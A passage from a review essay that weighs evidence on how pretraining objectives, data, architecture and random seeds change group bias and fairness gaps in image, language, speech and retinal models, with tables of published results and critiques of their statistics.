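| Light skin with pleasant, dark with unpleasant | −0.13 | −0.11 | −1.09 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 0.96 |
| European Americans with pleasant, Native Americans with unpleasant | 0.84 | −0.66 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −1.32 | −1.15 |
| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant | −0.12 | 1.68 | 0.10 | −1.02 | −0.55 | −1.15 |

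DINO's representations place European Americans closer to the pleasant images, while MAE's place Native Americans closer. Brinkmann and colleagues give MAE and MoCo as their example of opposite biases on this test, but the effect sizes they report for those two models have the same sign. Other associations appear whatever the objective. All six models associate family more with women than with men, and place Arab-Muslims further from the pleasant images than other people. Brinkmann and colleagues reasonably attribute these shared associations to the training images.

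The skin-tone test divides the models cleanly by type of objective, and brightness could explain why. The researchers found that many of the associations in the early layers, including those about skin tone and weight, were connected to low-level features such as pixel brightness. That would also help explain why four of the six models appear to prefer insects to flowers. A test that produces this odd result is probably measuring something besides social attitudes. Like the paired-sentence scores for language models, its effect size does not measure a gap between groups.

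In the paper's cleanest comparison, the researchers trained MoCo and MAE from scratch on ImageNet-1k with the same standard transformer. The effect sizes for gender and careers were 1.25 for MoCo and 0.50 for MAE. Adding about 159,000 images in which the researchers had edited people's gender lowered MoCo's effect size to 1.04 and raised MAE's to 0.55. Changing the objective made a much larger difference than adding the images, and the effect of the images depended on the objective. The result also goes against the paper's general finding that models like MoCo have fewer biases than models like MAE, so an auditor could not judge a model's bias by its type of objective alone.

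The published effect sizes also make it possible to compare objectives with changes to the network. Averaging the absolute change over all fifteen tests gives these figures:

| Models compared | Main difference | Average change in effect size |
|---|---|---|
| DINO and MAE | Type of objective | 0.73 |
| iGPT small and large | Network size | 0.61 |
| BEiT and MAE | Version of masked reconstruction | 0.54 |
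| DINO with 16-pixel and 8-pixel patches | Patch size | 0.38 |
| MAE base and huge | Network size | 0.21 |

The type of objective has the largest effect, but only by a small margin. Halving DINO's patch size reversed one association, between European rather than Asian Americans and images representing "American", from −0.86 to 0.32. Models trained with the same objective can therefore have opposite biases. The paper gives no results for repeated runs, so some of each figure may be due to the random seed.

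*FairSSL* (2025) compared ways of training on paired data, including chest X-rays with text. For the X-rays, every method used the same design of image and text encoder. In some results, contrastive training appeared to favour accuracy over fairness. On the X-rays it could balance the two well, but methods that instead reduce duplication among the numbers in a representation could still do better.

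### Filling gaps or predicting the next word

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) offers an unusually well-matched comparison of language models. Its Ettin suite pairs an encoder with a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same shape and were trained on the same text, but the encoder learned to fill in masked words and the decoder to predict the next word.

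The attention pattern changes along with the objective. An encoder can use the words on both sides of the word it is processing, while a decoder can use only the earlier ones. The suite therefore tests the objective and the attention pattern together, and the attention pattern is arguably part of the architecture.

In a case study of gender bias, Weller and colleagues used WinoGender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations. Each model predicted the pronoun in sentences split evenly between male and female stereotypes. Encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than decoders did. Both preferred male pronouns to female ones, decoders slightly more so, and the larger models generally used more female pronouns. The researchers also tested the two types differently, having encoders fill in a blank but scoring complete sentences for decoders.

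The paper gives exact figures for the harder task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. For a subset called "Gotcha", the table also lists accuracy by the pronoun's gender.

| Model | Accuracy, all sentences | Gotcha, female pronouns | Gotcha, male pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 400 million | 70.3% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Decoder, 400 million | 55.3% | 51.7% | 54.2% |
| Encoder, 1 billion | 68.2% | 65.8% | 65.8% |
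| Decoder, 1 billion | 56.7% | 50.8% | 53.3% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, and most of the smaller models are not far above that. The 400-million-parameter encoder is 15 points more accurate than its decoder twin, so the objective and attention pattern together have a large effect on accuracy. But the gap between female and male pronouns is zero for both encoders and 2.5 points for both decoders. Each of the Gotcha figures has a standard error of more than 4 points, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. The same is true for every pair in the suite. The objective and attention pattern clearly changed which pronouns the models prefer and how well they resolve them, but there is no good evidence that they changed the gap in accuracy.

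Weller and colleagues also took the finished models and trained them on the opposite objective for another 50 billion tokens. The 400-million-parameter encoder's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 54.0% after it switched to predicting the next word. The decoder's accuracy stayed at about 55% after it switched to predicting masked words. The order of the objectives therefore matters too, and a label such as "masked language model" does not fully describe a training recipe.

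### Learning with and without labels

If labels contain prejudice, a model that learns mostly without them might treat groups more equally. Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on three health datasets in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*. They used the same data and basic design to train a small convolutional network either with labels alone or with contrastive pretraining followed by training on labels.

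Their main measure, which they call parity deviation, is how far the ratio between two groups' rates, such as selection rates or false positive rates, is from 1. Values below 0.2 count as acceptable. AUC in the table measures ranking quality, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Parity deviation, supervised | Parity deviation, self-supervised | AUC, supervised | AUC, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
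| Death in hospital (MIMIC) | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Depression (GLOBEM) | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Sleep or waking (MESA) | No significant difference | No significant difference | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The largest improvement comes from the depression task, but neither model is much better than guessing there, so a fairer error pattern matters little. The mortality result is more relevant, but the improvement is small, and the average includes both improvements and declines. Among patients predicted to survive, death rates differed between insurance groups by a factor of 1.79 with the supervised model and 2.01 with the self-supervised one.

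Yfantidou and colleagues tested one basic network and one contrastive objective, so their study provides little evidence about other designs or masked reconstruction. They describe comparing more than 100 models, but that number is a conservative estimate of how many combinations of settings they tried while tuning.

The self-supervised results also come from the best of several ways of training on the labels, which kept the middle of the network's three layers frozen. In the mortality task, the ratio of selection rates between the sexes was 1.16 with this method, 1.26 with the supervised model, and 1.92 when all the pretrained layers stayed frozen. Here the later training mattered more than the choice between supervised and self-supervised learning, so an auditor who knew only the pretraining objective could have guessed wrong about which model was fairer.

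### Speech models that differ in many ways

The evidence that objectives matter is weaker in speech recognition. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on every layer of eight speech encoders. Most had learned from unlabelled audio, but Whisper had learned from transcribed and translated speech. They compared errors by age, gender, dialect and native language, using recordings of 1,038 speakers for most of the analysis.

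All eight encoders had roughly the same pattern, in which the layers that gave the most accurate speech recognition also tended to have the largest gaps between groups, with children and non-native speakers worst off. For speaker identification, the most accurate layers had the smallest gaps. In this case, the pattern changed with the task built on the encoder but not with the pretraining objective. Further training for speech recognition improved accuracy but barely changed the gaps, even with a method designed to make the model fairer.

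These encoders also differed in size (100 million to 300 million parameters), training data (960 to 680,000 hours of audio) and architecture (one was a conformer). These differences could hide an effect of the objective by offsetting it. But it would be quite a coincidence if they produced the same pattern in every model, including one trained only on French. It seems more likely that some speakers are harder to model whatever the recipe, or that the test recordings contribute to the gaps.

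A companion study, *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026), tests how well six encoders identify individual speech sounds after identical training for speech recognition. The gap between the best and worst dialect groups ranged from 4.5% for the larger WavLM model to 7.7% for a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on English audiobooks. A wav2vec 2.0 model of the same size pretrained on 53 languages had a gap of 6.2%, so the difference in data could account for about half of the range. Two sizes of WavLM, pretrained on the same audio, differed by a further 0.8 points. The pretraining objective could explain some of the remaining difference, but the study cannot isolate its effect.

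In *The Voice of Equity*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) built two systems that detect cognitive impairment from short recordings. One adapts Whisper, and the other combines mHuBERT, an encoder that learned from unlabelled speech, with a separate language model that reads a transcript. They argue that supervised pretraining on many languages supports more equal performance, and that self-supervised pretraining makes a system more sensitive to changes in older voices.

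The mHuBERT and Whisper systems had similar results, which does not support the claim that the pretraining objective changes how a model treats groups. The true positive rate for the oldest group was 46.2% with mHuBERT and 46.5% with Whisper, both far below the rate for the youngest group. The rate for Spanish speakers was 12.5 points lower than for English speakers with mHuBERT and 14.4 points lower with Whisper. More than 90% of the Spanish recordings were of people reading sentences aloud, which may reveal less about cognition than the more varied English tasks. The gender gap was under half a point in both systems.

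Even if the gaps had differed, the pretraining objective would be only one possible cause. Whisper learned from about seven times as much audio as mHuBERT, and the two systems differ in size, design and how the researchers adapted them. By contrast, the rate for the oldest group rose to 59.4% with mHuBERT and 55.1% with Whisper when Haghbin and colleagues kept the pretraining the same but gave more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and diagnosis.

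The X-ray experiment supports the weak form of the argument. Comparing MoCo and MAE on a fixed network adds evidence of a large shift in associations, though not of a gap in decisions. Supporting the strong form also requires knowing how large such effects typically are and estimating the effect of architecture just as carefully. Lotfinia and colleagues came closest to doing both, but they compared two sizes of the same network design and repeated runs only on the smaller one.

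## How much does the pretraining data change group gaps?

Developers can use the same objective and network but train on very different text or images. Yahia and colleagues studied how this affects social bias by scoring more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a language model saved during training. Some come from 25 models that differ only in their pretraining data. These models have 1 billion parameters each and are part of *DataDecide* (2025), a suite built to compare training corpora. Another ten runs differ only in their random seed and use Pythia, a smaller model with 410 million parameters.

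They used two sets of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). They scored each sentence by taking the logarithm of the probability the model gives it and dividing by the sentence's length in bytes, since longer sentences are otherwise less probable. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher, so 50% is neutral. It ignores the size of the difference, so a small change in training can flip many near-ties.

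### Removing, mixing and filtering text

| Training corpus | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.29% | 60.40% |
| Dolma without Flan (worked examples of language tasks) | 55.28% | 61.40% |
| 25% DCLM, 75% Dolma | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% DCLM, 50% Dolma | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% DCLM, 25% Dolma | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15% | 61.92% |
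| DCLM, top 10% by quality classifier | 57.30% | 62.92% |
| DCLM, top 3% by FineWeb-Edu classifier | 52.00% | 59.97% |
| Falcon+CC | 56.05% | 61.68% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by quality classifier | 59.75% | 63.68% |

Removing a source from Dolma, an open corpus of web pages, forums, code and other material, changed the overall scores by less than a point. Without Reddit, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions, so whether the removal reduced racial bias depends on the test.

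The StereoSet score peaked at 63.49% with a mixture of 75% DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, and 25% Dolma, compared with 60.97% for Dolma alone and 61.92% for DCLM alone. If the peak is real, a developer cannot predict the bias of a mixture by averaging the scores of its ingredients. But it could be chance, because each mixture had only one run, and two runs of the same Pythia recipe typically differ by about a point on StereoSet. On CrowS-Pairs, the score rose with the share of DCLM.

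The effect of filtering depended on the corpus. Keeping the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM-Baseline, though the fall is small enough to be seed noise. A different classifier, built to pick out educational text, had the largest effect in the study. Keeping only its top 3% of DCLM-Baseline cut the CrowS-Pairs score by more than 7 points, almost to neutral. Three milder filters based on the same classifier also lowered scores on both tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

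### Are the differences larger than seed noise?

Across the 25 recipes, the standard deviation of the overall score was 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 on StereoSet. Across the ten seeds, it was 1.21 and 0.84. Each recipe was run only once, so the recipe figures also include seed noise. Subtracting the seed variance leaves a standard deviation for recipes of about 1.3 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. By that estimate, changing the corpus changes the score about as much as changing the seed does. On CrowS-Pairs, the variance across recipes is 2.1 times the variance across seeds, but with 25 recipes and ten seeds, the ratio would have to reach about 2.9 to be significant at the 5% level. This test alone therefore leaves it uncertain whether recipes have any effect.

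This comparison is rough because the Pythia runs are less than half the size of the DataDecide models and learned from three times as much text. If small models vary more between seeds, the subtraction removes too much. Comparing DataDecide's own seeds would be a better test. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) notes that DataDecide includes three seeds for every corpus and size, but Yahia and colleagues used only the default one.

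Scores for particular types of bias vary much more than the overall score, but much of that variation may be noise. For physical appearance, the ten Pythia seeds ranged from 45.83% to 65.28%, a spread of 19.44 points, compared with 15.28 points across the 25 recipes. But CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs on physical appearance. Deciding each pair by a coin toss would produce scores with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, the same as across the seeds. An auditor who compared two recipes on this category alone could easily attribute a difference to the corpus when it came from the random seed.

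Yahia and colleagues conclude that different recipes largely preserve the same bias profile, the pattern of scores across types of bias. Their figures support this. In all 25 models, the disability score was at least 67.7% and the sexual orientation score was below 50%. Except for the educational filters, few corpus changes would alter the verdict of an audit with a tolerance of a few points. This is evidence against the strong form of the argument.

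All 25 models have the same architecture, so the result doesn't show that architecture matters more. The finished 1-billion-parameter models of two release families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, scored 59.7% and 55.9% on CrowS-Pairs. Both scores fall within the range of the 25 recipes. Most of the 25 corpora also draw on the same web crawl, so training on less similar data might produce larger shifts. In Indonesian, *IndoBias* (2026) compared three corpora that differ more from one another. The bias score was 58.5% after training on a largely unfiltered web crawl, 55.5% after Wikipedia and 54.6% after news articles, which is still a modest range of about 4 points. Adding Javanese and Sundanese text to the Wikipedia corpus raised the score in every language tested.

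### When in training does the bias appear?

Yahia and colleagues followed OLMo 2 from its random starting weights to its release. The 1-billion-parameter model began with a CrowS-Pairs score of 46.1%. It reached 58.1% after about 7% of pretraining, around when its gains on general language tests began to level off, and finished pretraining at 59.7%.

The researchers suggest that the model learns stereotypes the same way it learns other patterns in language. To test this, they counted how often the two relevant words in each sentence, such as a nationality and an adjective, occur within 40 words of each other in a sample of the training text. They compared this count with the count expected from each word's frequency. Models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when its two words were more strongly associated in the training text than those in the alternative sentence, even after the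 researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent at the start of training and consistently present from step 2,000.

Later training changed little. OLMo 2's overall score was still 59.7% after its developers trained it to follow instructions. Some category scores shifted, but the drop in sexual orientation from 48.4% to 40.9% is a difference of only seven pairs out of 93. Yahia and colleagues infer that effective debiasing has to take place during pretraining, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The test measures which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and post-training can change a model's answers without changing that. Deng and colleagues raised accuracy on BBQ by 13 points with a single training question.

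The study also found that the weights of the published OLMo 2 1B base model have almost no similarity to those of the published Instruct model, which was apparently trained from another checkpoint. An auditor therefore can't assume from the shared name that the Instruct model is a further-trained copy of the base model, or that a result for one applies to the other.

### Datasets and architectures in image-text models

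In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of data and architecture together, which Yahia and colleagues did not do. They studied 131 CLIP models, covering 26 datasets and 55 architectures. A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. The researchers ran 26 association tests on each model, similar to those Brinkmann and colleagues used, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. A positive effect size means that the model associates groups with pleasant things as people tend to, for example more with young people than with old people.

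They then fitted a regression of this form:

*effect size = baseline + architecture family + dataset family + log(model size) + log(dataset size) + adjustments for the type of test + error*

The adjustments give each kind of test its own baseline and its own response to model size and dataset size. Each of the other terms estimates how much the effect size changes with one factor while the rest stay constant.

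Dataset family predicted bias best. The reference was CC12M, whose developers replaced people's names with a generic "person" marker. Models trained on DFN, a dataset selected by a neural network, had effect sizes 0.608 higher than models trained on CC12M. Effect sizes for seven other dataset families were 0.314 to 0.399 higher than for CC12M, and all seven differences were significant. Architecture family, model size and dataset size had no significant effect.

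This large-scale result supports the strong form of the argument less firmly than it first appears to. Apart from DFN and the reference dataset, the datasets with significant coefficients have similar estimated effects, so switching between LAION and DataComp, say, would hardly change the expected bias. Only 17 of the 131 models have convolutional image encoders, and every text encoder is a transformer, so the study covered little architectural variety. The researchers also had to group architectures and datasets into broad families because the regression did not converge with individual categories.

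Dataset and architecture also overlap in these models. The EVA models were trained on Merged-2B, and Google trained its SigLIP models, which have a different training objective, on WebLI. The coefficient for such a dataset partly measures the developer's other choices. The regression also treats the 3,406 test results as independent observations and has no term for the individual model, although the 26 results from one model share its peculiarities. This is pseudoreplication again, and it makes the coefficients look more certain than they are.

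The pooled effect size is also an imperfect measure of social bias because some of the tests compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. These tests produced by far the largest effects, and models that performed better on general image tasks showed stronger associations on them, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. DFN produces unusually accurate models, so part of its high coefficient may come from these associations rather than from social bias.

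In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) reached a more favourable view of filtered data. They tested 194 image-text models from 16 families, trained on 24 datasets, and measured each model's accuracy for the group it served worst. One task was to tell whether a celebrity is blond, where the worst-served group is usually blond men. Models trained on DFN-5B had the highest average accuracy for the worst-served group, 86.2%, although its dataset family had the strongest associations in the other study.

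The two findings are compatible because the measures are different. Accuracy for the worst-served group can rise just because a model improves for everyone, and in this study it correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on ordinary image recognition. A developer choosing a dataset could cite either study, depending on whether they are concerned about what the model associates with people or how often it is wrong about them.

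Sarridis and colleagues also found that dataset size was a more consistent predictor than model size. The correlations were close on the celebrity task (0.57 for dataset size and 0.48 for model size) but far apart on a task about cars (0.41 and 0.05). On the car task, the study also found a gap of 25 points between a curated dataset and an unfiltered one of similar size. The groups in that task are combinations of vehicle, background and nearby object, not groups of people, so the figure indicates how much data can matter for misleading cues in general. It also compares averages over different sets of networks.

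*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that increasing the number of image-text examples from 10 billion to 100 billion reduced differences in performance between groups but did not weaken associations between gender and occupation.

### Tracing associations back to the data

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of about 200 million people in the images of one of these datasets. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", they calculated how often the accompanying images showed only women rather than only men. They then measured how strongly CLIP models trained on the dataset associate the same word with women or men.

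A straight line through these points accounts for roughly 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender associations, depending on the test images. The relationship held across 12 CLIP models. The researchers found similar results for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, when they counted how many of its pictures for each word showed women. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions used these words alongside images of people who were not white.

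The 60–70% is a share of the variance between words within one model, such as the difference in how strongly it associates "sailor" and "nurse" with men. The strong form is about why one model is more biased than another, so it needs a share of the variance between models. The figure still makes the causal story more plausible, since the models' associations follow the contents of their data quite closely.

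### Eye photographs from London and Shanghai

The cleanest comparison of how pretraining data affects accuracy gaps between groups of people comes from medicine. In *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on retinal photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and another on retinal photographs from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. Each cohort supplied 904,170 images, and the training pipelines were identical. They used two pretraining objectives, then adapted every model to detect diabetic eye disease and compared the results on Moorfields patients.

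| | London | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 68.9 | 47.3 |
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Women | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Ethnicity | Mixed, 45.9% White | All Chinese |

The models did better on the age groups more common in their pretraining data. In one test of detecting diabetic retinopathy, the Shanghai model's AUC was 0.073 higher than the London model's for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for those over 70. Replacing the data therefore shifted the gap between the youngest and oldest patients by 0.12. The two models performed similarly for patients in between and did not differ significantly overall, so a buyer who looked only at the overall figure would have missed the change.

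Sex and ethnicity had no such pattern. The Shanghai model was trained only on data from Chinese patients, yet it sometimes did better than the London model on White and Black patients. For White patients with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, its AUC was 0.111 higher, which is a larger difference than either of the age differences above. The pretraining data may therefore affect ethnic gaps, but Zhou and colleagues found that its ethnic make-up did not predict the direction of the change.

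The London and Shanghai cohorts differ in cameras and disease rates as well as demographics. The London images come from hospital patients, 8.7% of whom had diabetic retinopathy, compared with 1.4% in Shanghai's community screening. To isolate the effect of age, the researchers replaced about a third of the London images with 300,000 synthetic ones that resembled the eyes of young people in Shanghai. In some tests, the new model detected retinopathy significantly better in young patients, without a general loss of performance. This is good evidence that age was at least part of the cause. However, the five seeds in the main comparison changed only the fine-tuning, so the study does not show how much repeating the pretraining would change the gaps.

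### When does rebalancing help?

If a group is rare in the training data, the obvious remedy is to raise its share by collecting new examples, repeating existing ones or discarding some from the larger group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. They fine-tuned models on fixed-size datasets of chest X-rays, skin photographs and online comments, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

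Changing the pretraining data sometimes affected group gaps substantially and sometimes not at all. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was trained without any of them. The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Some groups that were rare in the pretraining data gained nothing from a larger share, nor did some of the groups on which the original model performed worst.

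Alloula and colleagues propose that the answer depends on how far apart the groups already are in the model's representation. They compare people with the same diagnosis or label, and measure the separation between groups from 0, where the two groups overlap completely, to 1, where they do not overlap at all. If the groups overlap, then an example from either teaches the model much the same thing. If they are far apart, the model needs examples from both. For two models that share a representation and differ only in the mix of groups used to train the final layer, the researchers prove that

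*difference in a group's accuracy ≤ 2 × separation + difference in overall accuracy*

With a separation of 0.01 and equal overall accuracy, rebalancing can change a group's accuracy by at most 2 points. As the separation grows, this guarantee soon becomes too loose to be useful. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the separation between low and high digits was 0.17, which allows a change of 34 points. The practical case for the hypothesis therefore depends on the experiments, where separation and sensitivity to the mix were strongly correlated in most settings. When the researchers trained a model to reduce the separation, its sensitivity fell from 0.01 to zero, which fits the hypothesis but is a very small change.

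They then used the method on two large radiology models that differ in their pretraining. Images taken from different angles or with different procedures were the most separated, followed by age, ethnicity and gender. As predicted, balancing the fine-tuning data by angle or procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. But the average can rise without the gap closing, and dividing patients into white and non-white could hide groups that would benefit from balancing.

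The retinal results fit this account. Age visibly changes the blood vessels of the eye, and the retinal models' representations separated patients clearly by age, only partly by ethnic group, and not by sex. A developer could measure this separation before paying for new data, but an auditor with only black-box access could not.

### Comparing the size of the effects

| Study | Change in the data | Result |
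|---|---|---|
| Yahia and colleagues | 25 English corpora | Standard deviation of 1.8 points in CrowS-Pairs score, compared with 1.2 for seeds |
| Yahia and colleagues | Keeping the most educational 3% of a corpus | CrowS-Pairs score 7 points lower |
| *IndoBias* | News instead of a web crawl | Bias score 4 points lower |
| Ghate and colleagues | DFN instead of CC12M | Association effect size 0.61 higher |
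| Zhou and colleagues | Shanghai instead of London | AUC 0.073 higher for the youngest patients, 0.047 lower for the oldest |
| Alloula and colleagues | Balancing X-rays by angle or procedure | Average group accuracy about 3 points higher |

The numbers in the table are on different scales, so they can't be ranked against each other. The AUC figures are the closest to what auditors mean by a group gap, while bias scores and association effect sizes measure something else. But the AUC figures come from a comparison where the data differed far more than the corpora in DataDecide differ from one another.

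It is fairer to compare each shift with other sources of variation in the same study. For language models, changing the corpus typically has about as large an effect as changing the seed, though a few corpus changes have much larger effects. The retinal study has no repeated pretraining runs for comparison. Only the CLIP regression compares data with architecture. It finds a much larger effect for data, but the architectures in its collection of models were mostly alike, and many of the datasets belonged to particular developers.

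## How much do group gaps change when the same training is repeated or tuned?

In the study by Yahia and colleagues, retraining a language model with a new seed changed its bias score about as much as switching to a different corpus. Group gaps in errors and decisions also vary between runs of the same recipe, sometimes enough to change an audit's verdict.

### Why equally accurate models can differ

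Training reduces a network's average error, but many different sets of weights reach nearly the same average, a problem called underspecification. Small groups also have little effect on the average. If 5% of the training examples come from a minority, a model that is wrong about 10% of people in each group has the same overall error as one that is wrong about 9.5% of the majority and 19.5% of the minority. Both models score the same on the training objective, so an arbitrary choice such as the order of the examples can determine which one the developer gets.

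In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), retrained models often varied much more in their selection-rate gap than in their accuracy, so retraining might help find less discriminatory models. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports a similar pattern in predictions of reoffending, where runs had roughly the same overall error but subgroup error rates could vary widely. Each run in these two studies used a different sample of the data, so the studies probably show more variation than a new seed alone would produce.

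### Repeating the same recipe

Some of the earliest evidence comes from BERT. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained five copies of its base version that differed only in their random seed. After further training to classify sentiment as positive or negative, the copies averaged 91.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On the CrowS-Pairs sentences about religion, the standard deviation of the bias score was 8.0 points. Aribandi and colleagues advised practitioners to limit their conclusions to the checkpoint they had tested.

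In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT with different random seeds and used each in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured gender bias as the correlation between the system's treatment of 60 occupations and US statistics on the gender of workers in those jobs. A correlation of 0 means no such bias. Accuracy stayed close to 62.6% across seeds, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

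Sellam and colleagues also changed the recipe by training each copy a little longer on text with swapped pronouns, which lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. This improvement of 0.16 is much smaller than the range between seeds, so someone who compared one ordinary run with one modified run could have concluded that the change made the bias worse. The researchers could detect the improvement because they compared each copy before and after the extra training.

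Group gaps can change between training runs even when the seed is fixed. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers 16 times each with the same code, data, hardware and seed, and the models still differed. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition, which affects rounding, can change from run to run. The tiny differences that result can grow over thousands of updates. For one classifier of celebrity photographs, the gap in selection rates between men and women ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points. For another, one run had a disparity of 17.9% and a second had 20.4%, on opposite sides of a 20% threshold that has featured in a US legal case.

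The 12.6-point range was the largest that Qian and colleagues found across 189 combinations of training method and measure. For a basic model that labelled everyday objects, the overall gap in selection rates changed by less than 0.1 points across the 16 runs. But that gap is an average over many labels, and the disparity for a single label could go from 0% in one run to 100% in another. Qian and colleagues also reviewed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning and found that only 11 used repeated training runs.

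### The order of the data

*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the variation to the order in which a network processes its training examples. The main experiment used a small network that predicted whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women was defined as the average of the differences in their true and false positive rates. Across 50 runs, this gap ranged from roughly 6 to 9 points, while a standard accuracy score varied by less than a point.

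They then varied one source of randomness at a time. When 50 runs had different starting weights but used the same data order, their gaps rose and fell almost together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the runs had the same starting weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The pattern was the same for a task about employment and one about smiling faces.

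The order has such an effect because some groups are small. Women with high incomes were the rarest group in the training data. Between the 100th pass through the data and the end of training, the percentage whose predicted class changed at least once was almost twice as high among these women as in any other group. Overall accuracy barely moved because changes in one direction offset changes in the other.

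The last few batches of training data affect group gaps most. When Ganesh and colleagues took networks with different training histories and trained them further on the same sequence of batches, the networks' gaps converged well before the end of one full pass. Placing batches with equal numbers of higher- and lower-earning women at the end narrowed the gap about as much as established fairness methods did, while another order widened it. Both orders contain the same examples, so an auditor with a complete list of the training data but not its order would miss the cause.

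This also suggests that auditors could estimate run-to-run spread from a single run. If the latest batches largely determine the gap, checkpoints from successive passes of one run should vary about as much as the final checkpoints of separate runs. In the income experiment, the two distributions were almost indistinguishable, and using one run took a fiftieth of the computation. But these were small networks that had made 300 passes through the data. Large language models often see most of their data only once and make smaller updates towards the end of training, so their late checkpoints may vary much less than separate runs would.

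### Six seeds and five compression factors

In September 2026, Ginjala and colleagues compared how much the seed and a deliberate design choice each affect speech recognition. In their system, Granite-Speech-2B, an encoder turns a recording into a series of frames, a projector condenses the frames into fewer audio tokens, and a language model writes the transcript. The released version turns every 15 frames into 3 tokens, a compression factor of 5.

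Ginjala and colleagues trained the system further at compression factors of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which give between 168 and 63 tokens for ten seconds of speech. Because stronger compression gives the language model less detail about the sound, they expected it to do the most harm to speakers whose speech the system already recognizes poorly. They used six seeds at factor 5 and three at factors 3 and 8. Every run started from the same released weights and used the same 460 hours of audiobook recordings. Training changed only the projector and some small additions to the language model, leaving the encoder and the language model's original weights frozen.

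The researchers tested each run on Fair-Speech, a set of 26,471 recordings with labels for the speaker's ethnicity, gender, age and other characteristics. Across the six seeds, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points. The usual 95% interval for a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide. A standard fairness report would have included only this interval and omitted the larger variation between seeds.

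To compare the effects of seed and compression fairly, they took the nine runs that combine three seeds with three compression factors and calculated how much of the variation in each gap came from the seed and how much from the compression factor.

| Groups compared | Measure | Compression | Seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Normalised gap | 8.3% | 85.3% | 6.4% |
| Ethnicity | Worst-to-best ratio | 40.6% | 53.2% | 6.2% |
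| Accent | Normalised gap | 1.1% | 91.0% | 7.9% |
| First language | Worst-to-best ratio | 15.4% | 59.1% | 25.5% |
| Socioeconomic status | Worst-to-best ratio | 28.0% | 46.3% | 25.7% |
| Gender | Normalised gap | 87.5% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Age | Normalised gap | 90.8% | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The seed affects the ethnicity and accent gaps more than compression does, while compression matters more for gender and age. For ethnicity, though, the seed's share of the variation falls from 85% to 53% when the measure changes from the normalised gap to the worst-to-best ratio. The high seed shares also mean that each seed had a similar effect at all three compression factors. For example, a seed that widened the ethnicity gap at factor 3 tended to widen it at factors 5 and 8 too, as one would expect if the order of the data were responsible.

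There are two reasons to treat the paper's main result, on ethnicity, cautiously. Ginjala and colleagues chose its measure in advance, but would keep it only if the seed's standard deviation was at least 1.5 times that of compression. The actual ratio was 2.82, so they kept it. Because this rule prevented a weak seed effect from becoming the main result, the published figure is probably too high. They also report a p-value of 0.009 from a test that shuffles the seed labels within each compression factor. Nine runs allow only 36 distinct outcomes of that shuffle, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/36, or about 0.028.

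### Did some of the speech runs simply fail?

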